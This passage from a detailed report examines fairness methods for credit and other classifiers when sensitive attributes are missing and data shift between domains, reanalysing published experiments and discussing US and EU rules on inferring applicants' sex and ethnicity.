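### Smaller gaps from fewer positive predictions

As in the loan test of PCCS, a gap may be small simply because few people receive a positive prediction. Liang and colleagues do not report how many positive predictions each model made, but their accuracy and F1 scores give a good idea. F1 combines precision and recall, and for the positive class it equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where TP is the share of people who are true positives. Rearranged:

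TP = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

On CelebA, F1 fell from 0.443 to 0.390 while accuracy barely changed. Together, these figures imply that true positives fell from 5.4% of all photographs to 4.4%, a drop of 19%. If the true positive rate fell by that proportion for both women and men, the equal opportunity gap would also shrink by 19%. The reported gap shrank by 20%, so nearly all of the improvement could have come from a model that labels fewer people attractive, with no change in how it treats women relative to men.

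On COMPAS, with race as the sensitive attribute, the model instead appears to have made more positive predictions. F1 rose slightly while accuracy fell by 6.4 points, which implies about 22 more positive predictions per 100 defendants, 14 of them wrong. In COMPAS, a positive prediction normally means that the person is likely to reoffend. The parity gap fell from 14.1 points to 8.5, but a court would be unlikely to regard the additional errors as minor.

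COMPAS by sex holds up better. True positives rose a little, from about 28.6% to 30.0% of defendants, while the equal opportunity gap fell by more than two-thirds, so a general cut in positive predictions can't explain the result. (These figures are approximate because they start from averages over five runs.)

### How much comes from adapting the predictor

On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, Liang and colleagues separated the effect of debiasing against a predicted attribute from the effect of adapting the predictor. The table gives gaps in percentage points, with standard deviations.

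| Version | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 12.8 ± 1.5 | 13.7 ± 0.5 |
| Debiasing with an unadapted predictor | 6.2 ± 1.4 | 7.7 ± 0.7 |
| Debiasing with an adapted predictor | 5.0 ± 1.4 | 4.2 ± 0.8 |

FairDA reduced the parity gap by 7.8 points. Debiasing with an attribute predictor trained on the source domain and left unadapted accounted for 6.6 of those points, and adaptation added 1.2, less than one standard deviation. For equal opportunity, the unadapted predictor accounted for 6.0 of the 9.5-point reduction. Adaptation accounted for the other 3.5, well outside the variation between runs. Adaptation seems to help, but a lender would get most of the benefit by training an attribute predictor on data from its home country and using it abroad unchanged.

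That conclusion rests on a single, unusual experiment. FairDA removed 61% of the parity gap on COMPAS by sex, 40% on COMPAS by race and 20% or 21% everywhere else. These results don't show how much each of the two parts contributed to the smaller gains.

Some of the 6.6 points may also have nothing to do with sex. An adversary restricts what the classifier can learn, which might make its predictions more even across groups whatever the adversary is trained to predict. *FairSplit* controls for this by rerunning its method with randomly shuffled sensitive labels. With those labels, the method did no better than ordinary training, so its gains must have come from real information about groups. The same control would be easy to run for FairDA.

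Another problem is that the test set is small. A quarter of the COMPAS target is about 1,100 people. If a fifth of them are women and positive rates are near 50%, sampling error alone makes the parity gap uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. Comparing two models on the same people is more reliable, but the standard deviations in the table may reflect only differences between training runs. In *From Fragile to Certified*, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) trained one model per dataset, kept it fixed, and measured its fairness gap on repeated samples of 1,000 people. The gap varied widely from sample to sample.

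Their remedy certifies the worst gap over every population within a set distance of the sample. It would not help our lender because it requires the true sensitive attribute. It also holds the group proportions fixed, so it leaves out the attribute shift that FairDA's theory depends on.

Kenfack and colleagues independently reimplemented FairDA and tested it with no shift between domains. It roughly halved the parity gap on Adult but removed only a fifth of it on COMPAS.

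### WFC on biographies

Leteno and colleagues tested WFC on biographies labelled with 28 occupations. For each occupation, they took the difference between women and men in the true positive rate, which is the share of, say, actual surgeons whom the model labels as surgeons. They then combined the differences into one number:

fairness score = 100 × (1 − √(average of the squared differences))

A score of 89 therefore means a typical difference of 11 points. Squaring gives large differences more weight. A model would score 89 if it had an 11-point difference in every occupation, or if it had no difference in 27 occupations and a 58-point difference in the other. Each occupation counts equally, however few people work in it.

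The table shows how the score changed with the attribute predictor's training data. The researchers made the "reduced descriptions" by deleting gendered words from the generated ones.

| Training data for the predictor | Predictor accuracy | Classifier accuracy | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor, no fairness penalty | – | 82.3 | 85.1 |
| Reduced descriptions, no adaptation | 75.3 | 82.5 | 86.8 |
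| Reduced descriptions, η = 0.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 87.4 |
| Reduced descriptions, η = 1 | 98.0 | 82.4 | 88.7 |
| Reduced descriptions, η = 2 | 95.9 | 82.5 | 87.2 |
| Full descriptions, no adaptation | 98.4 | 82.4 | 88.9 |
| Synthetic sentences, no adaptation | 98.1 | 82.2 | 88.9 |
| 1% of the biographies, with true gender | 99.0 | 82.4 | 89.0 |

With true gender labels for 1% of the training set, WFC gained 3.9 points. It gained 1.7 points with the unadapted predictor and 3.6 with the best adapted one, without losing accuracy. Adaptation therefore supplied about half of the available gain, a larger share than for the parity gap in FairDA's ablation, but only because the researchers had first degraded the source data. With the full descriptions, a predictor trained without any biographies did as well as the best adapted one.

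Leteno and colleagues attribute the higher fairness score to the predictor's higher accuracy, but the results fit that explanation only loosely. The score rose by 0.4 points when accuracy went from 75.3% to 95.9%, and by another 1.5 points when accuracy went from 95.9% to 98.0%. WFC's penalty uses the predictor's hidden layer rather than its labels, so η may also affect the score by changing that layer.

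Even when everything goes well, a typical difference of 11 points also remains. Most of it does not come from the missing attribute. In the same comparison, the highest score among methods that train on everyone's true gender was 90.8, and that model's accuracy was 79.4%, three points lower than WFC's. With text representations from a newer language model, the unconstrained classifier scored 86.1, WFC 90.0 and the best method with full gender labels 92.7.

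### How realistic the tests are

Splitting one dataset in two gives the source and target the same columns, the same definitions and usually the same collection process. Datasets from two different countries rarely have all of this in common. Liang and colleagues justify splitting COMPAS by age because people of different ages differ in their willingness to disclose their sex and race. That reasoning is sensible, but nobody in the data withheld this information. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *Face4FairShifts* that such artificial splits often fail to produce meaningful shifts in the features.

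WFC's test is better in this respect because its source and target are separate datasets, although the source texts are synthetic or machine-generated. The test also covers only gender in English text, which transfers unusually easily. Leteno and colleagues could not repeat the test on their tweets because they lacked a second dataset labelled by dialect.

FairDA's experiments also omit a run with the target's true attributes. A lender would want this comparison because it would show how much errors in the predicted attributes reduce fairness. WFC comes close to it with the predictor trained on 1% of the biographies, which is 99% accurate. The omission matters a good deal on Adult, where Kenfack and colleagues brought the parity gap below one point with true attributes, while FairDA left a gap of at least 8 points. The two studies also differ in their data, shift and debiasing method, so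 errors in the predicted attribute may explain only part of the difference.

The experiments also lack a comparison with a classifier debiased on the source using true attributes and then applied to the target. As explained earlier, such a classifier would keep its demographic parity gap under the attribute shift that FairDA's theory assumes. If it did as well as FairDA, the lender could skip attribute prediction. All six sources contain A and Y, so Liang and colleagues had the data to make this comparison.

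Splits of a single dataset can still be hard tests. In *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, Stan and Rostami trained on white people with more than 12 years of education in the Adult data and tested on non-white people with less than 12. The share earning over $50,000 was 47% in the source and 9% in the target. An ordinary classifier had a parity gap of 34 points between women and men. Their method, which aligns the domains and debiases in both, reduced the gap to 1 point, while balanced accuracy fell from 63% to 62%.

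Two of their other splits went badly, even though their method uses sensitive attributes from the target:

- The first had a target of 778 people over 70 with little education. The method cut the parity gap from 90 points to 1, but its balanced accuracy was 52%, and guessing would give 50%.
- The other was the smallest split, from COMPAS. The method ended with a parity gap of 100 points, which means that it gave every member of one sex a positive prediction and every member of the other a negative one.

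Stan and Rostami blame the second result on a lack of data, since the distance between two distributions is hard to estimate from few records. FairDA and WFC depend on similar estimates, but make them without the target's sensitive attributes.

### Fair models in new hospitals

Medical researchers have studied naturally occurring shifts. In the studies below, they knew patients' age, sex or race in the target domain, but trained without this information and used it afterwards to measure or diagnose unfairness. None of them predicted a missing attribute. Their results are most relevant to methods such as PCCS, which train a classifier in one domain and use it in another. FairDA and WFC train the classifier on the target, so for these methods the results help show whether the attribute predictor's assumptions are plausible.

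Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions from about 12,000 cases at 17 sites in two US states. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points on new US cases, but by 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

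To find out why, they drew a diagram of which variables cause which, and tested each variable in turn. They weighted the two datasets so that the variable's causes had the same distribution in both, then checked whether the variable itself still differed. Everything did:

- Patients in Colombia were older, with a median age of 44 against 40.
- Among patients of the same age and sex, three of the 27 diagnostic categories had significantly different frequencies.
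- The images differed even for patients with the same condition, age and sex. Older women with one common type of growth had a median of five photographs per case in Colombia and three in the United States.

This is much harder than the attribute shift or covariate shift that FairDA's and WFC's theories assume. The third finding also rules out the assumption under which the equal opportunity gap stays constant. The meaning of the attribute changed too, since US clinicians usually recorded the patient's sex while Colombian patients reported their own.

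In a second study, Schrouff and colleagues predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. They trained on 17,641 patients from general units and tested on 10,442 from cardiac units in the same Boston hospital. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but looking only at the gap would miss a change in which groups were served well. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among the worst served in the general units and among the best served in the cardiac ones.

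They then corrected the model on the source data, making true and false positive rates nearly equal across age groups there. In the cardiac units, the same correction raised the gap in those rates from 5 points to 16, and the accuracy gap from about 7 points to 11.4. Similarly, a lender that removes unfairness among its old customers could increase it among its new ones.

A chest X-ray model that is fair on data from one hospital is not always fair on data from others. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, only one of which recorded race. They measured fairness by the gap between groups in how often a model missed disease. Models that were accurate in Boston were also accurate elsewhere, but whether fairness transferred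 depended on the disease and the attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For collapsed lungs and combinations of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 pairings of disease and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3.

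Yang and colleagues also show that the gap between two groups in the target equals their gap in the source plus the difference between the two groups' changes in error rate. One model from Stanford misclassified sick women and sick men as healthy at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of 3.2 points.

The largest shifts are in image data. Lin and colleagues collected 100,000 faces in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and had at least three people label each face for gender, race, age and other features. They took six methods designed for fairness under shift, trained them on three of the styles with sensitive attributes, and tested them on the fourth. When the task was to recognise elderly faces, the methods left parity gaps of 12.5 to about 15 points between women and men. Five fairness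 methods left gaps of 7 to 9 points on the same collection when no style was held out.

The comparison is rough because the two sets of methods are different. The test also has no baseline without a fairness method, so it can't show whether the six methods helped. The difference between two national loan markets is also probably smaller than the difference between photographs and cartoons.

### Choosing settings without the target's attributes

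Every method here has weights to set, and most published results come from researchers who could see the target's sensitive attributes when they set them. Leteno and colleagues chose WFC's settings on labelled validation data, using a rule that includes the fairness score and therefore requires true gender. Liang and colleagues do not explain how they chose α and β for each experiment, and they base their recommended range on true gaps measured in one target, again COMPAS by sex.

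Access to the sensitive attributes does not guarantee a sensible choice of model either. The rule for WFC picks the model closest to an ideal point that combines the best accuracy and the best fairness score of any method. On the tweets, with a low fairness weight, this rule picked a model with a fairness score of 99.5 but an accuracy of 50.4%, about what random guessing would achieve with two classes. An untrained classifier can score high on fairness because it performs equally badly for every group. At another stage of the same training, accuracy was 73.0% and the fairness score was 68.5.

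The X-ray results suggest that a lender would do better to choose the model whose internal representations reveal least about a customer's group than the one with the smallest gap among its old customers. Yang and colleagues first discarded models whose accuracy on the source was clearly below the best. Among the rest, they compared eight ways to choose a model with source data alone, over 42 combinations of hospital data, disease and attribute. Choosing the models that revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps in new places, on average, than choosing those with the smallest gap in the source data. Two of the six training methods remove group information with an adversary. One of these, based on the domain-adversarial training described earlier, had the smallest average gap in new places.

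That supports FairDA's adversarial approach, although Yang and colleagues trained their adversary on true attributes, which FairDA does not. The lender could apply the same rule to models trained on its old customers. It would still be relying on an average result, and another rule may have done better in some of the 42 combinations.

### Failures, causes and evidence

The table includes failures from earlier sections where an experiment supports them.

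| What goes wrong | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attribute predictor gets worse as training continues | Alignment forces the same group proportions on both domains | Digit recognition tests by Zhao and colleagues, in which target accuracy peaked early and then fell |
| The measured gap is small but the true gap is large | Predicted attributes contain errors, which may also be related to the classifier's decisions | COMPAS audits by Zhu and colleagues: about 2 points measured, over 10 true |
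| The gap narrows but the decisions get worse | Training changes how many people receive a positive prediction | FairDA on COMPAS by race, and probably on CelebA |
| A fair model becomes unfair in a new place | The shift harms one group more than another | Skin conditions, 1.05 to 12.86 points (Schrouff and colleagues); X-rays, almost 0 to 3.2 points (Yang and colleagues) |
| A correction made on the source makes the target less fair | Several parts of the distribution change at once | Intensive care, 5 to 16 points (Schrouff and colleagues) |
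| The classifier sorts people by sex alone | The shift is large and the target is very small | Smallest COMPAS split in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift* |
| The lender chooses the wrong model or settings | Fairness in the source is a poor guide to fairness in the target | Negative correlation in 5 of 16 X-ray combinations (Yang and colleagues) |
| A test gives the wrong impression of the gap | The sample contains too few people from one group | Repeated samples of 1,000 people (Ehyaei and colleagues) |

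## Whether an organisation may infer an attribute it did not collect

An organisation may lack a sensitive attribute because the law forbids it to ask, because people declined to answer, or because it preferred not to know. US lending has examples of all three. If our lender's new market were the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, would bar it from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Liang and colleagues state this ban without its exceptions, and so do Wang and colleagues. The current text, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, lets lenders ask in several situations:

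- **Self-tests, (b)(1).** A lender may ask in order to check its own compliance with the Act. It must tell applicants why it is asking, that they need not answer, and that it may not discriminate based on the answer or a refusal.
- **Titles, (b)(2).** A form may ask for a title such as Ms. or Mr. if it marks the question as optional.
- **Required monitoring, (a)(2).** Lenders must ask for certain home loans and small-business loans.
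- **Special-purpose credit, (a)(3).** A lender may ask in order to decide who is eligible for certain programmes.
- **Voluntary collection, (a)(4).** Some lenders that are exempt from the reporting rules for home or small-business loans may collect the same data anyway.

Regulation B's ban on inquiring about applicants' characteristics does not obviously apply to a lender that predicts sex from phone use, because the lender has not asked anyone. The regulation even provides for some inference, since a lender running a self-test must warn applicants if it will use their surname or appearance to fill in answers they leave blank. The self-test exception comes from the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, a 2003 rule whose summary describes the ban as covering "inquiring about, or noting" applicants' characteristics. Storing a prediction looks much like noting a characteristic, but the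 regulation's current text mentions only inquiring.

### Surveys get more legal protection than predictions

A lender that tests itself for discrimination may produce evidence for a lawsuit against it. Regulation B reduces this risk by making the results of a self-test privileged, so regulators and applicants generally cannot use them in a case under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the test shows a likely violation, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege.

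The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* protects a lender's self-test only if it produces information that the lender could not have derived from its loan files. A survey of applicants can qualify, but a statistical analysis of existing files does not. The rule therefore probably does not protect an audit that predicts sex from application data, though other privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, may apply.

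The lender must also design and use the test specifically to check compliance. It could use applicants' answers to measure its fairness gap, but it is less clear whether it could use them to train or tune a model, as some methods described earlier require.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deciding on the basis of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is producing unequal outcomes without sufficient business justification. A fairness gap is mainly evidence of disparate impact. In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. In its July examination procedures, the CFPB (2026) says it will not follow the parts of the shared federal procedures that refer to disparate impact.

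The ban on asking about sex and race remains, so the lender still lacks the data but has less legal reason to estimate them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) warns that courts may not accept the agency's reading of the Act. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group NCLC, argues that the rule severely weakens the agency's enforcement of fair lending.

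Weaker enforcement may matter more than any technical obstacle. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders test for discrimination. Participants said examinations by regulators drove this testing more than lawsuits did. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The interviews took place before the rule changed and included nobody from smaller lenders.

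### Inferred attributes in the European Union

EU data protection law treats sex and ethnicity differently. Article 9(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the processing of personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin" unless an exception applies (quoted by the Council of European Dentists, CED 2026). Article 9 also covers religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex. A lender that predicts applicants' sex therefore needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, but not an Article 9 exception.

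A prediction of ethnicity probably needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 covers data that reveal sexual orientation indirectly, in a case about a public declaration of interests that named a person's partner (C-184/20). In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A lender therefore could not avoid Article 9 by arguing that its predictor is often wrong. But neither case involved predictions as weak as those from the Taiwanese credit data, and a probability close to the population average arguably reveals nothing about the individual.

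Article 4a of the AI Act now permits some use of special-category data to detect and correct bias. The European Union added it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and deleted Article 10(5), which had given a similar permission to providers of high-risk systems. (Providers are, broadly, the companies that develop a system, and credit scoring of individuals is generally high-risk.) Article 4a(1) keeps the permission for these providers, and Article 4a(2) extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the providers and users of other AI systems, without obliging them to look for bias.

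The processing must be strictly necessary, and the lender must meet every condition in Article 4a(1):

- (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- (b) The lender limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- (c) It controls and documents access, and only authorised people have it.
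- (d) No other party receives or accesses the data.
- (e) It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- (f) Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

Condition (a) is difficult to meet with FairDA or WFC when the attribute is ethnicity, because the lender would have to explain why it could not use PCCS, which makes no predictions about new applicants, or estimate the gap from group totals. Condition (d) limits where the source data can come from. Another company could not use Article 4a to hand over its customers' ethnicity records, although it might be able to share a trained attribute predictor if the predictor did not reveal personal data.

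In a joint opinion in January, EU data protection authorities had asked for narrow limits, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards (National Law Review, 2026). A separate proposal would amend the GDPR to add an exception for special-category data that end up in AI training sets, whereas Article 4a concerns the deliberate use of such data to find and correct bias (ZTFR, *The Digital Omnibus and AI*).

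### What the lender does with its predictions

Many objections to inference apply to some uses of a prediction and not to others.

| Use of the predicted attribute | Methods | What the lender needs to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Store or use it for each person | Separate approval thresholds, imputed gender as a model input, audits that keep a BISG probability for each customer | A prediction linked to each person |
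| Use it only during training | FairDA, WFC, FairDSR | A credit model that does not need the attribute |
| Estimate only group totals | Quantification, ranges of possible gaps | Estimated shares, or a gap or range for the whole group |

PCCS does not appear because it uses only recorded attributes from the old market.

Using a predicted attribute to decide on a loan carries the greatest legal risk in the United States. A lender that sets one threshold for predicted women and another for predicted men treats applicants differently because of their predicted sex, even if it aims to close a gap between the two groups.

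FairDA and WFC avoid this at the moment of decision, but they use the attribute in training, and many US lenders consider even that too risky. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that people in the industry do not think they can use demographics directly when building a model. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the law, and practice varies. One engineer's firm had debiased models with generative adversarial networks, which are related to FairDA's method, and found this "way more impactful" than removing features one at a time. Another firm's lawyers allowed engineers to train many models and use demographic data only to compare the results.

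*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) also uses group labels only in training. The method flags a feature if some range of its values contains too high a share of one group. A fixed limit of 95% would be unfair to small groups. To reach it, values in the range would have to be 19 times as common among members as among non-members for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614 times as common for a group of 3%. Sharma therefore fixes the ratio and calculates a separate limit for each group. A second model then learns to adjust the flagged feature so that it reveals less about group membership. Once that model is trained, neither it nor the credit model needs anyone's group label.

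Group totals reveal the least, but some methods of estimating them, such as SLD, first compute a probability for each person. Matching the average features of each group avoids this step. Totals can also expose people if the lender calculates them repeatedly. If an audit of 100 approved applicants counts 40 women, and a repeat without one applicant counts 39, that applicant is a woman. One bank in the interviews let its modellers use an automatic bias estimator but limited the number of runs, partly because enough runs could become a "backhanded way" of getting demographic information.

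### How lenders' routines limit these methods

Many US lenders separate the people who build models from those who test them for discrimination, and only the testers see demographic data. Some modellers cannot see the test results. One engineer described colleagues who learned that a model had failed and had to change it without knowing how. FairDA would be hard to use under this arrangement, because the people training the credit model would need a predicted attribute for every applicant. The testers could estimate group totals without changing the arrangement. Some firms have begun to let modellers run the tests themselves, after they have built the most accurate model they can.

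Small losses of accuracy are another obstacle. Some lenders choose the fairest model whose performance is within 1% or 2% of the best, but others accept no loss. PCCS and FairDA lost some performance in their tests, so they would fail the strict rule, but WFC might pass it. Two participants called the strict rule inconsistent, because the same firms let a model's performance decline by several per cent before retraining it.

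### Arguments for and against inference

The main argument for inference is that a lender can't correct a disparity it hasn't measured. Awasthi and colleagues add that even preliminary evidence of bias can help staff obtain resources for a more careful evaluation, and Black and colleagues' interviews support this. By describing its use of BISG, the CFPB gave lenders a way to test for racial disparities they might not otherwise have measured. Some insurance regulators have taken a similar view. Xin and colleagues report that a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter in New York anticipate the use of inferred attributes.

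Awasthi and colleagues also raise two objections. Every predictor makes mistakes, and misgendering someone can cause substantial harm. A predictor built for an internal audit may also be used for other purposes, with unintended consequences. For example, a marketing team might use it to choose which applicants see an offer.

The harm from misgendering depends partly on how the lender uses the label. A woman whom FairDA misclassifies during training never sees the label, and the lender can delete it. But her misclassification can still make the correction less effective, and a predictor with two categories cannot correctly classify someone who is neither a woman nor a man. Article 4a's rules on reuse and deletion address part of the second objection, but they apply only to special-category data. Sex is not in that category, so the rules do not cover a predictor of sex. They do cover ethnicity,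 but the lender may still have the predictor after deleting its predictions.

Consent is harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues note that some people withhold their gender in health surveys because they value their privacy or think it irrelevant, and some job applicants do so because they fear discrimination. They also cite a figure that only 14% of teenage users share complete profiles on Meta. A lender that predicts an applicant's missing answer overrides the choice to withhold it, even if the lender means to protect the applicant. Using the weak predictors that Zhu and colleagues prefer doesn't give people a say either. Calculating group totals without predicting any individual's attribute comes closer to meeting the objection.

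Critics of the US car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013 objected instead that guesses about borrowers' race were too unreliable to justify large penalties. The errors described earlier partly support this objection, since proxies can exaggerate a disparity as well as hide it. But the objection is stronger against treating one estimate as proof than against using it to decide where to investigate.

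Inference can also discourage lenders from collecting better data. Black and colleagues found that regulators' acceptance of BISG had given lenders a "perverse incentive" to avoid asking about race, even where the law allowed them to ask. This seems to me the most serious practical objection, because a lender that relies on predictions indefinitely never finds out how inaccurate those predictions are.

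### Asking people, or asking someone who knows

Voluntary self-reporting respects people's choices, but those who answer may differ from those who do not. Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 women and 620 of 1,000 men, then surveys them all. Among men, 30% of both the approved and the refused reply. Among women, 40% of the approved and 20% of the refused reply, which gives 200 approved women and 100 refused. The survey therefore suggests an approval rate of 67% for women and 62% for men, a gap of 5 points in women's favour, when the true gap is 12 points in men's favour. Asking before the decision would avoid this particular bias.

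A trusted intermediary is an outside organisation that holds people's demographic data. The lender sends it the decisions and receives only the gap between groups. US rules leave some room for this, because a lender does not lose the self-test privilege by sharing results with an independent auditor. In the EU, condition (d) would prevent the lender from passing on ethnicity data it holds under Article 4a. An intermediary could collect the data itself, but if it neither provides nor uses an AI system, it would need another legal basis, such as applicants' explicit consent.

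An intermediary would probably also recreate the problem lenders already have with their internal separation. The modellers might learn from its report that a gap exists, but not how to reduce it. To help with training, the intermediary would have to test many candidate models, and each result would reveal a little more about the people in the data.

Secure linkage uses true attributes that another organisation already holds, such as those in a population register. Both organisations use a shared secret key to turn names and dates of birth into codes, and a third party matches the codes and calculates the gap between men and women. The lender never sees anyone's sex, and it does not have to assume that women in the new market resemble women in the old one. But the lender needs a register that covers its applicants and a legal right to use it. Matching can also fail more often for one sex.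 If women are more likely than men to change their surname when they marry, matching will miss more of them, so the lender should compare approval rates for matched and unmatched applicants before it trusts the result.
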